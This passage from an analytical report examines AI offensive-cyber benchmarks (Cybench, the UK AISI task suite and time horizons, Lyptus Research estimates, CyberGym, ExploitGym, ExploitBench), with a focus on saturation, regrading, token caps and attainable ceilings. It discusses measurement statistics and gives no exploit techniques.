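| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 60% | pass@1 | 37 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 79% | pass@1 | 37 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 93% | pass@1 over 30 trials | 37 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100% | pass@1 over 10 trials | 35 | Anthropic |

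The rise from 25% to 60% is the least reliable in the table because it coincides with a new tester, a new harness and a shorter task list. Anthropic's agent could manage several terminals at once, while the main agent of 2024 ran one command at a time. Set-up or luck also affected the early scores. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of the tasks when Zhang and colleagues tested it and 20% in Princeton's single run.

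Contamination became harder to rule out over time. Nearly half of the tasks appeared after the training cutoffs of most 2024 models. Claude Opus 4.6, however, was trained on data up to May 2025, by which time all 40 tasks and their solution scripts had been online for months. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger of older tasks with a result from NYU CTF Bench. Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 competition finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training cutoff. The 2023 finals may simply have been harder for the model. Nobody has measured how much memorized material contributed to the later Cybench scores.

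### How 93% became 100%

Secondary accounts differ on whether Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on single attempts or only with 30 tries. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a pass@1 of 93% and a success rate of 100% with 30 trials. In the chart that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April, the same model has a pass@1 of 100%. According to a note under the chart, the company had found that some successful submissions were wrongly graded as failures. It had also reduced the suite from 37 tasks to 35.

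The changes also raised the scores of two other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) had reported 90%. The last column below shows the largest possible effect of dropping two tasks alone, assuming the model had failed both every time.

| Model | February, 37 tasks | April, 35 tasks, regraded | Maximum from dropping two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 89% | 84% |
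| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 100% | 98% |

If the April chart uses the same runs, regrading accounts for about half or more of Opus 4.5's ten-point rise. For Sonnet 4.6, the shorter list could account for nearly all of the rise.

In February, Opus 4.6 appeared to fail about one attempt in fourteen. After the corrections, it hardly ever failed on the 35 remaining tasks, according to the April chart, so most of the earlier failures were probably grading errors or came from the two dropped tasks. The highest attainable pass@1 score had been below 100%, but this wasn't visible in the pass@30 score because Opus 4.6 had at least one accepted answer on every task. Stanford HAI's figure of 93% for the best Cybench score matches the uncorrected result.

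Anthropic attributes the missing tasks to infrastructure, which gives no reason to think they are unusually hard. But without results for them, Mythos Preview's score on the original 40 tasks could be anywhere from 87.5% to 100%, and Opus 4.6's February score anywhere from 86% to 93.5%.

### Slower in points, steady in log-odds

The published scores can be converted to log-odds, the scale on which steady progress in the logistic model forms a straight line.

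| Model | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | – | −1.6 | – |
| o3-mini | 25% | 7.5 | −1.1 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 35 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 19 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 14 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 7 | Infinite | Undefined |

The last three gains were 19, 14 and 7 percentage points, shrinking because scores were approaching the ceiling. Opus 4.5 came out two months after Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 followed about two and a half months later. The monthly gain fell from 9.5 points for Opus 4.5 to 5.6 for Opus 4.6, but in log-odds it was about 0.5 both times. Opus 4.6 had a larger total gain in log-odds than Opus 4.5 (1.3 against 0.9), but 37 tasks are too few to distinguish the two, so the difference doesn't prove that progress accelerated.

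Corrections to the test changed scores almost as much as a new model did. They raised the log-odds of Opus 4.5's score by 0.8, to 2.1 (89%), while its original lead over Sonnet 4.5 was 0.9. The April chart has no revised score for Sonnet 4.5, so comparing its original 60% with Opus 4.5's revised 89% counts part of the correction as progress.

The revised scores also put Opus 4.6 level with Mythos Preview at 100%. If neither model failed a single trial, adding half a success and half a failure to each model's total would put Opus 4.6 ahead in log-odds, at 7.7 against 6.6, only because it had 30 trials per task and Mythos Preview had ten. More trials give a better estimate of how reliably a model solves these 35 tasks, but not of how well it would do on harder ones. Even for tasks of the same kind, solving 35 out of 35 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 8.2%, at 95% confidence.

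CyberGym, a harder test in which agents reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, separated the two models. Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%.

Cost can distinguish models with the same score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview both solved 20% of the tasks on Princeton's leaderboard, but the run cost $13 with Claude and $118 with o1-preview. But prices change for commercial reasons, and a cheaper run doesn't show that a model could solve harder tasks.

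### What Anthropic used instead

Anthropic called Cybench saturated in February, when it still believed that Opus 4.6 was failing 7% of the time. Its wider set of CTF challenges, which included Cybench, had also stopped distinguishing between its models. Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 each solved 45 of the 49 challenges, with the same number in every category. Both had solved every Cybench task they attempted, so each model's four failures, two in cryptography and two in exploitation, came from other challenges.

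Anthropic still published a Cybench score for Mythos Preview in April, but added that the benchmark "is no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". The company was considering whether to keep reporting CTF results, partly because of saturation. It also thought CyberGym and work on real code better reflected what a model can do, and had the model look for unknown vulnerabilities in real programs.

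Another replacement test used Firefox 147, a version of the web browser in which Opus 4.6 had already found bugs. The model received 50 groups of crashes and had to turn one into an attack that ran its own code and copied a secret file. It had five trials per group, or 250 in total. The test covered the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally contains it, so success was not a complete attack on Firefox.

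The 250 trials provide less information than 250 independent tests would. In almost every successful run, the model relied on the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes it started from. A model that learned to exploit those two could therefore jump from a low score to a high one. Anthropic ran a second version of the test without those bugs, and Mythos Preview again did best. It could use four different bugs, whereas Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably.

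Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two most useful bugs. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that the model recognized these bugs as the best candidates but could not exploit them, and explored the alternatives more thoroughly only once they were gone. If so, the original score partly reflected fixation on a promising but failing approach, a known limitation of hacking agents. The second version exposed this by changing the available paths, which Cybench's fixed puzzles do not do.

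By September 2026, the cyber tests in Anthropic's summary of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym.

### What short puzzles could reveal

While Cybench was still hard, its subtasks offered a simple test of planning. They guide the agent through each task, so an agent that has the skills but cannot plan should do much better with them. Across the eight models of 2024, the average success rate rose only from 9.7% without this guidance to 10.9% with it. Some models improved, including GPT-4o (12.5% to 17.5%), but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15%. The limit of five steps per subtask may have hidden part of the benefit. Still, the small difference suggests that most failures on these puzzles came from a lack of skill or insight.

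The hardest task, Robust CBC, fits this reading. Its solution combines several ideas from cryptography, and no model could carry out the attack even when a subtask named the technique. Unless it has memorized the solution, a model that now solves such a task has overcome a real weakness in cryptographic reasoning, rather than in planning a long attack.

Cybench could also expose poor recovery from failed steps, though only on a small scale. In one run, GPT-4o left out the newline character that its interactive terminal needed to execute a command. It attributed the failure to the terminal and issued eight more commands before including the character, then omitted it again. An agent that often made such mistakes would fail many tasks under a 15-step limit. With longer runs and 30 attempts, the same agent could still get full marks.

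Cybench has no defender, so being easy to detect never affected an agent's score, even when the tasks were hard. During an attempt at Robust CBC, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began scanning about 65,000 network addresses to find the target server. With an interactive terminal, it noticed that the scan was too slow, stopped it and found the server by checking ten addresses. This was a good recovery, but on a monitored network the first scan might already have revealed the agent.

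## The UK AI Security Institute's task suite: difficulty in human hours

Cybench's first solve times are a poor guide to how long one expert would need, so they differ from the ratings AISI gives its own tasks, which are based on expert working time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses these ratings to express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Unlike a percentage score, this scale has no ceiling in principle, because tasks can always be made longer. In practice it ends at the longest task in the suite, which takes an expert 12 hours. Two models released in April 2026 reached that limit.

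### Ninety-five tasks in four tiers

AISI calls the collection its narrow suite because each task tests a specific skill on a self-contained target. The skills include reverse engineering, web exploitation, cryptography, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In spring 2026 the suite had 95 tasks. AISI keeps them private, which makes contamination less likely than with Cybench.

The tasks fall into four tiers by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) defines the tiers and gives the number of tasks in each for a 70-task subset that AISI uses for comparisons with older models.

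| Tier | Experience a person would need | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The labels are approximate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had described apprentice-level tasks as needing less than one year of experience.

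No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the best models solved most of them a year later. The last column below is an inference. All four percentages fit 21 tasks with five attempts each, and AISI used five attempts for this tier in April.

| Model | Success on expert-level tasks | Successes, if there were 105 attempts |
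|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 |

On that count, GPT-5.5 leads Mythos Preview by three attempts, or about 3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference would be about 6 points even if all attempts were independent, so the gap is too small to tell the two models apart. AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview a few weeks earlier, and that 4-point change in one model's score is larger than the gap between the two models. GPT-5.5's lead of 19 points over GPT-5.4 is nearly three standard errors and much harder to attribute to chance.

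In these tests, models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The two new models scored around 70% on the expert tier, which left room to measure improvement or decline and clearly separated them from their predecessors. The time horizons AISI calculated for the same two models were much less informative.

### From successes to a time horizon

AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It turns these times into time horizons using a method from METR, a research non-profit that measures how well models do software work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes first estimating the human time for every task, then fitting a logistic curve to each agent's results.

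The curve relates success to the logarithm of task length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds and t is the human time for the task. The fitted values of a and b are those that make the observed successes and failures most probable. A larger a means a more able model. The log-odds of success fall by the slope, b, each time t doubles. This is the Rasch model again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and an adjustable slope.

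The 50% horizon is the task length at which success and failure are equally likely. The log-odds there are zero, so log₂(t) = a / b. At the 80% horizon, success is four times as likely as failure, so the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39, and log₂(t) = (a − 1.39) / b.

Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length (b = 0.69), and it solves four-hour tasks half the time.

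| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. If its slope were half as steep and its 50% horizon stayed the same, its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes. Converting one horizon into the other therefore requires knowing the slope.

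AISI mostly reports the 80% horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, it was 16 minutes. The horizon measures the time an expert would need for the task, not the model's running time.

A few long tasks can shift the whole fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's software horizons, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but none lasting two to four hours. Those failures pulled the curve down and put the 50% horizon at 59 minutes, at the bottom of the one-to-two-hour range. The critique also points out that only 14 tasks were in the part of the scale that mattered most.

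### When a model solves every long task

AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight human hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

Failures on long tasks show where the fitted curve bends down. Without them, the data give a lower limit on the horizon but no upper limit. The table shows this for six tasks, each treated for simplicity as 12 hours long and attempted once. As before, the odds of success halve with each doubling of length.

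| True 80% horizon | Chance of solving one 12-hour task | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 50% | 1.6% |
| 12 hours | 80% | 26% |
| 24 hours | 89% | 49% |
| 4 days (96 hours) | 97% | 83% |
| 40 days (960 hours) | 99.7% | 98% |

Success on all six tasks makes a time horizon of three hours implausible. The longer the horizon, the better it fits the results, so the best fit is infinite. More attempts at the same tasks would raise the lower limit somewhat, but only harder or longer tasks could set an upper limit.

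The upper limit on GPT-5.5's horizon depends on a single task. AISI measures uncertainty by bootstrapping, which here means drawing 1,000 random samples of the tasks and runs, with replacement, and refitting the curve to each. Any given task is missing from about 37% of the samples, so in more than a third of the refits GPT-5.5 has no failure on any task of eight hours or more, and its horizon can exceed the measurable range. AISI attributes both models' very wide upper error bars to their near-perfect results on the longest tasks.

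The expert-tier scores seem inconsistent with this ceiling. GPT-5.5 failed 29% of its attempts at expert-level tasks with 50 million tokens, yet it solved all six of the longest tasks with no token cap. Either the failures came from tasks that take an expert less than eight hours, or AISI fitted the horizons to an older part of the suite with fewer expert-level tasks. The first explanation is quite possible, because a task can require rare knowledge without taking long. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, while easily completing others that people find hard.

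The time horizon also fails as a measure if a model's failures are among the shorter tasks, because the fitted slope then approaches zero. A flat curve at 90% never falls to 80%, so the model would have no measurable 80% horizon even though it still failed one attempt in ten. A suite's success rates can therefore still rank models when it can no longer measure their time horizons.

### Doubling times and what they leave out

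AISI plots the horizon of the most capable model at each date and fits an exponential curve to estimate the doubling time. A doubling time of m months means that horizons grow by a factor of 2^(12/m) per year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| February estimate with any one model left out | 4.1 to 5.0 months | 5.3 to 7.6 times |
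| AISI's calculation from METR's software horizons | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The February estimate covers the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Leaving out each model in turn shows that no single model created the trend. This check does not show how much the estimate would change with different tasks, and the same six long tasks affect every version of the fit. AISI notes that a larger sample could include long tasks that are harder or easier for models. AISI has only a few human timings for the six long tasks, and other experts might have been faster or slower.

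The estimate fell by 3.3 months between November and February, so the 0.9-month range from leaving out one model (4.1 to 5.0 months) is too narrow to serve as a margin of error for a forecast. Over a year, horizons would multiply by less than three under the November estimate and by almost six under the February one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above both trend lines. It is fairly certain that they were above the lines, though nobody can say by how much. Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025, growing at the February rate, would reach about 42 minutes by April 2026. AISI ranks Sonnet 4.5 slightly behind the best models of its time, so a fairer starting point might give 80 minutes. With the slope from the invented example, a model with an 80-minute horizon would solve an eight-hour task 40% of the time and all six such tasks 0.4% of the time. Mythos Preview's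 results are hard to reconcile with those rates unless success hardly depends on task length.

AISI leaves open whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Two points at the top of the scale are too few to tell. If the next models also solve every long task, the suite can give only lower bounds on their time horizons, and a curve through those bounds would flatten however fast the models improved.

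### The cap of 2.5 million tokens

AISI calculates its time horizons from attempts that use a simple harness and at most 2.5 million tokens, a twentieth of what it allows on its harder tasks elsewhere. Without the cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The fixed cap also lets AISI test models from 2024 and 2026 under the same conditions.

The cap restricts long tasks most. A budget of 2.5 million tokens amounts to about 9.4 million per hour of expert work on a 16-minute task, but only about 210,000 on a 12-hour task. A model equally skilled at both would be more likely to run out of tokens on the longer one. The budget therefore causes part of the decline in success on longer tasks that makes a horizon measurable. For example, GPT-5.5 did not always solve the sixth long task under the cap, but it solved that task every time without the cap.

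The trend measures ability under a token limit. A model can lengthen its capped horizon by learning to solve new kinds of task or by solving familiar ones with fewer tokens. Both matter to an attacker who pays for computing, but only the first makes new attacks possible. If a model needs 20 million tokens of trial and error to solve a task, the task does not count as solved.

This second effect probably makes recent progress look slower than it was. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. Going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens is more than four doublings. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% on AISI's simulated networks when the budget was raised from 10 to 100 million tokens. AISI's average run with a 50-million-token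 limit cost around $10, so cost is a minor obstacle for a determined attacker.

Older models gained less from extra tokens. According to AISI, many soon stopped making progress because they lost track of their situation, failed to recover from errors or could not plan far ahead, all known limitations of hacking agents. New models from November 2025 onward could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, which is some evidence that these weaknesses had lessened. A test capped at 2.5 million tokens ends before much of the work in which this improvement would appear. The evidence is indirect, however, because AISI gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier history to fit in memory, and it could not precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's.

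The cap distorts comparisons between models less. In July 2026, AISI compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), with older closed models. On the 70-task subset with 2.5 million tokens, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. On the full suite, by then 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens, it again performed about as well as the same closed models. Changing the budget and task list can raise every score without changing the order of the models, at least while none is near the ceiling.

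### Lyptus Research's separate measurement

Lyptus Research, a small AI safety group in Sydney, published its own estimates of hacking horizons in April 2026. It drew 291 tasks from seven public benchmarks, including InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the human times. According to the results quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months (about 4.3-fold growth a year) among models released since 2024. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 3.2 hours, both above the fitted trends.

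Lyptus and AISI used different tasks and experts, but both found a doubling time of about half a year or less. The rapid growth is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of AISI's private suite. But the two studies share METR's method, many models and a low token limit, so an error caused by any of these would affect both.

Lyptus's main results allowed two million tokens. Raising the limit to ten million increased GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At 5.7 months per doubling, that increase corresponds to ten months of progress across successive models.

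Some of the rise may come from the procedure. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned web summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. Such a rerun can correct unlucky failures but not lucky successes. If second attempts were independent and the odds of success halved with each doubling of task length, rerunning the failures without extra tokens would lift the horizon from 3.1 to about 7.5 hours. Attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, so luck must account for less than that. A fair test would also rerun the successes.

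The 10.5 hours are also an extrapolation. The longest human time in the same summary is 6.8 hours, so the fitted curve reaches 50% beyond the longest task. Lyptus's dataset was therefore close to the problem AISI had with its two newest models. In the funding application *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, Lyptus Research's founder, Sean Peters, acknowledges that the dataset "would certainly be saturated at higher token budgets". In a comment on the application, Joel Becker of METR, who had arranged earlier grants for the group, rates the study above AISI's comparable work, but his best guess is that the most recent models would saturate all of its tasks.

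### How the human times shape the trend

An earlier version of the Lyptus work shows how much the horizons depend on the human times. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks and found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes, with horizons doubling roughly every five months. Peters had relied heavily on the times of the fastest competition teams, and later agreed with a reader that this could be a significant reason why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists another weakness, that each model had only a single attempt.

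Most of the apparent jump from his 6 minutes to the 3.1 hours of early 2026 comes from the changed test. The two figures imply a 31-fold increase in less than a year, or a doubling about every two months. Lyptus measured old and new models with the same human times and found a doubling time of 5.7 months, which would give less than a fourfold increase over ten months.

A uniform proportional error in the human times would not change the doubling time. If every estimate were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the ratio between two models' horizons would stay the same. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) estimates a horizon from a human hacking competition, and the estimate depends on what share of the top teams count as experts.

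An error that stretches or compresses the scale is more serious. Cybench's first solve times run from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, or 9.5 doublings. The unsigned summary gives Lyptus's times for Cybench as 37 minutes to 6.3 hours, or 3.3 doublings. If both ranges cover the same tasks, a model family that advanced from the easiest to the hardest would gain 9.5 doublings on the first scale and 3.3 on the second. Its doubling time would be almost three times as long on the second scale, even though its successes and failures were the same. This is a good reason to time people on the tasks, as AISI has done for over a third of its suite, and to be cautious about the longest tasks, where it has the fewest timings.

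### Measuring the gap in months

In its July comparison, AISI measured progress by how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like the best closed models released four months earlier. In 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. This measure doesn't require estimates of how long tasks take humans, because it compares newer models with older ones. It works only while the models being compared score below the benchmark's ceiling. AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

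By December 2026, AISI was relying on a different kind of test for its newest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, which the two OpenAI models completed. AISI then found "no evidence" that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That judgment concerns capability since April and does not include a new doubling time for the narrow suite.

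The July results also suggest that skill on separate tasks develops before the ability to carry out a long attack. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow suite at all four difficulty levels. On the simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which put its lag at nearly seven months. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also cautions that an attack may stall because the model lacked the skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan, and the number of completed steps does not distinguish the two.

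## CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench: ceilings below 100%

The tasks in Cybench and AISI's suite were designed to be solvable, but a benchmark made from past vulnerabilities in real software can contain tasks that no hacker could complete. For example, a flaw may only allow an attacker to crash the program, when the task requires more than a crash. Nobody knows exactly how much these tasks lower the highest achievable score.

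Evaluators accepted this problem because CTF puzzles had drawbacks too. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) objected in *CyberGym* that the puzzles are idealized and that existing suites, with at most 200 tasks, were too small to give stable scores. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) noted in *ExploitGym* that leading models already did well on many of the older tests.

### What counts as a success

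CyberGym contains 1,507 vulnerabilities that Google found with OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds random input to open-source programs until they crash. The agent gets the unpatched source code and a short description of the vulnerability. It succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one, rather than by recovering a flag.

ExploitGym sets a harder goal. The agent starts with an input that triggers a flaw and must exploit that flaw to run code without permission. To prove it succeeded, the agent retrieves a flag, as in a CTF. An AI judge then reads the run's log to check that the agent used the intended flaw.

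*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives partial credit on a 16-step scale. An agent earns the lowest steps by reaching the faulty code, the middle ones by gaining controlled access to memory, and the last by running code of its own choosing.

| | CyberGym | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 1,507 in 188 projects | 898 (520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel) | 41 in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser |
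| Help for the agent | Description | Description and an input that triggers the flaw | Description and the repair |
| Full credit | A crash caused by the right flaw | Code execution through the right flaw | Code execution |
| Partial credit | None | None | 16 steps |
| Standard defenses | Not part of the test | Off in the main experiment | On |

### CyberGym's rise from 18% to 86%

In the 2025 paper, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the full set, at 17.9%. A full run cost about $3,000 in model fees, so the researchers also drew a random subset of 300 tasks, on which GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. The paper's conclusion gives 22.0% as the best result, but that score is hard to compare with Sonnet 4's 17.9%. Sonnet 4 ran without extended reasoning, and GPT-5's score has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points because of the smaller sample, against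 1.0 for Sonnet 4's.

Later Claude scores come from Anthropic's own runs on the full set. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CyberGym Benchmark* collects several of them, although it wrongly lists the 17.9% as a subset score.

| Model | Score on all 1,507 tasks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | Wang, Shi and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | Anthropic |
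| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67%, later revised to 74% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 83.1% | Anthropic |

In June 2026, OpenAI announced a CyberGym score of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Adjacent models in the top four are 0.7 to 1.8 points apart. Even if each model attempted every task, the standard error of such a difference would be about 1.4 points, so neighboring places in the ranking mean little.

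Part of the rise since 2025 comes from the change of harness, because Sonnet 4 had worked in a general-purpose coding agent with at most 100 steps. But models have also largely overcome an early weakness on tasks with longer solutions. In 2025, the two agents examined solved only about 10% of the tasks whose reference solution was longer than 100 bytes, which make up 65.7% of the benchmark. To reach 83.1%, Mythos Preview must have solved at least 74% of these tasks, even if it solved all the remaining ones.

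Contamination could explain some of that. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared four models' success on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after their training cutoffs and found no significant difference. However, those models all scored below 13%, and every vulnerability in the set was public by April 2025. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about models from 2026, which may have been trained on all of these vulnerabilities.

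### An attainable 95%, or less

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates the highest attainable scores on CyberGym and ExploitGym. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, needed the estimates for an index that combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks. It found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague, which leaves a maximum score of 95%. The benchmark's creators had earlier checked 300 tasks by hand and approved 96% of the descriptions.

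Mythos Preview's 83.1% is therefore 87.5% of what a perfect solver could score (83.1 / 95 = 0.875). It was 11.9 points below that 95% ceiling and 16.9 points below 100%.

An error in the assumed maximum hardly affects a gap measured in percentage points. The 16.1-point gap between Opus 4.6's original score and Mythos Preview's becomes 16.9 points if both scores are divided by 0.95. The effect on log-odds is much larger. With a maximum below 100%, the formula becomes ln(score / (maximum − score)), and the denominator shrinks toward zero as a score approaches the maximum. The table applies this formula to two pairs of models.

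| Assumed maximum | From Opus 4.6 (67%) to Mythos Preview (83.1%) | From GPT-5.5 (81.8%) to GPT-5.5-Cyber (85.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 95% | 1.07 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 1.42 | 0.67 |
| 86% | 2.10 | 2.40 |

From the same scores, an evaluator would conclude that the second improvement was a third the size of the first if they assumed a maximum of 100%, but larger than the first if they assumed a maximum of 86%.

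Epoch AI suspects that the ceiling is below 95% and calls CyberGym "essentially saturated". The instructions don't make it clear that a crash counts only if the described flaw causes it. Anthropic has reported that leading models crash the program on more than 95% of tasks when crashes from any flaw are counted, so many of the remaining failures may be crashes caused by a different flaw. Some of these failures are still valuable. In the 2025 experiments, agents produced 759 inputs that still crashed the repaired program, and from these the researchers identified nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.

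Several companies now claim scores above 90%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. If those claims are right, the maximum in their set-ups can't be as low as 86% or 90%. Either figure could still be correct for other runs, because clearer instructions would raise the maximum.

### The case for retiring CyberGym's main level

CyberGym has four levels of help. Level 0 gives the agent only the code. Level 1, the main one, adds a description of the flaw, and Levels 2 and 3 add details of the crash and the repair.

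The security company depthfirst wants the industry to stop using Level 1 as its primary measure of hacking skill. It argues that developers tune their systems to any fixed, public set of tasks. It also found that some failures came from the harness or from descriptions that didn't match the repair, so the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than security skill. Locating an already described flaw is also only one part of a security team's work. depthfirst has built a competing evaluation, but Epoch AI shares its view of the ceiling. Level 1 can still rank cheaper and weaker models.

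Switching to Level 0 would lower scores. GPT-4.1 solved 3.5% of tasks there, compared with about 9% at Level 1. But an agent at Level 0 isn't told which flaw the grader checks for, and it fails if it finds a different one, so the highest attainable score is even less certain.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor to CyberGym with 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. An agent has to find the flaw, prove it with an input that crashes the program, and write a fix. depthfirst recommends this kind of test, and would also count false alarms.

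### ExploitGym and its impossible tasks

ExploitGym's attainable maximum is much lower than CyberGym's. Its creators estimated, in correspondence with Epoch AI, that 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow code execution when the standard defenses are off. Epoch AI uses 65% as the maximum, or about 584 of the 898 tasks. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks within the two-hour limit, which is 17.5% of all tasks and 27% of the attainable ones. GPT-5.5 solved 120, or 13.4% and 21% respectively.

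The experiments prove only a lower bound on how many tasks can be solved. All the models together, including some runs with a six-hour limit, solved 239 tasks, or 27% of the set.

An agent that correctly decides that a task is impossible because the flaw can't lead to code execution also gets the same zero as one that gives up too soon on a solvable task. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. According to the records, Opus 4.7 often stopped after judging a flaw unexploitable. If about a third of the tasks are impossible, some of those judgments were right. Stopping early also kept its average cost per task to $3.40, compared with $21.76 for Opus 4.6.

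The rule about the intended flaw also affects the scores. When every captured flag is counted, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by only 226 to 210, because GPT-5.5 more often got in through a different flaw.

Epoch AI found that its results were not sensitive to the assumed maximum for ExploitGym, as long as it was at least 50%. In May, both leading models scored so far below any plausible ceiling that changing the ceiling in the formula had little effect on the calculated gap between them. By September, OpenAI was reporting scores of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra*).

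| Assumed maximum | Log-odds gap in May, Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5 | Log-odds gap in September, Astra over Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 65% | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 1.29 |

Lowering the maximum from 65% to 50% widens the May gap by about a tenth and the September gap by more than two thirds. Epoch AI published its finding in June, so it would need to be checked again for the newer scores. If the maximum is 65%, Astra's score of 42.4% means it had already solved about 65% of the attainable tasks.

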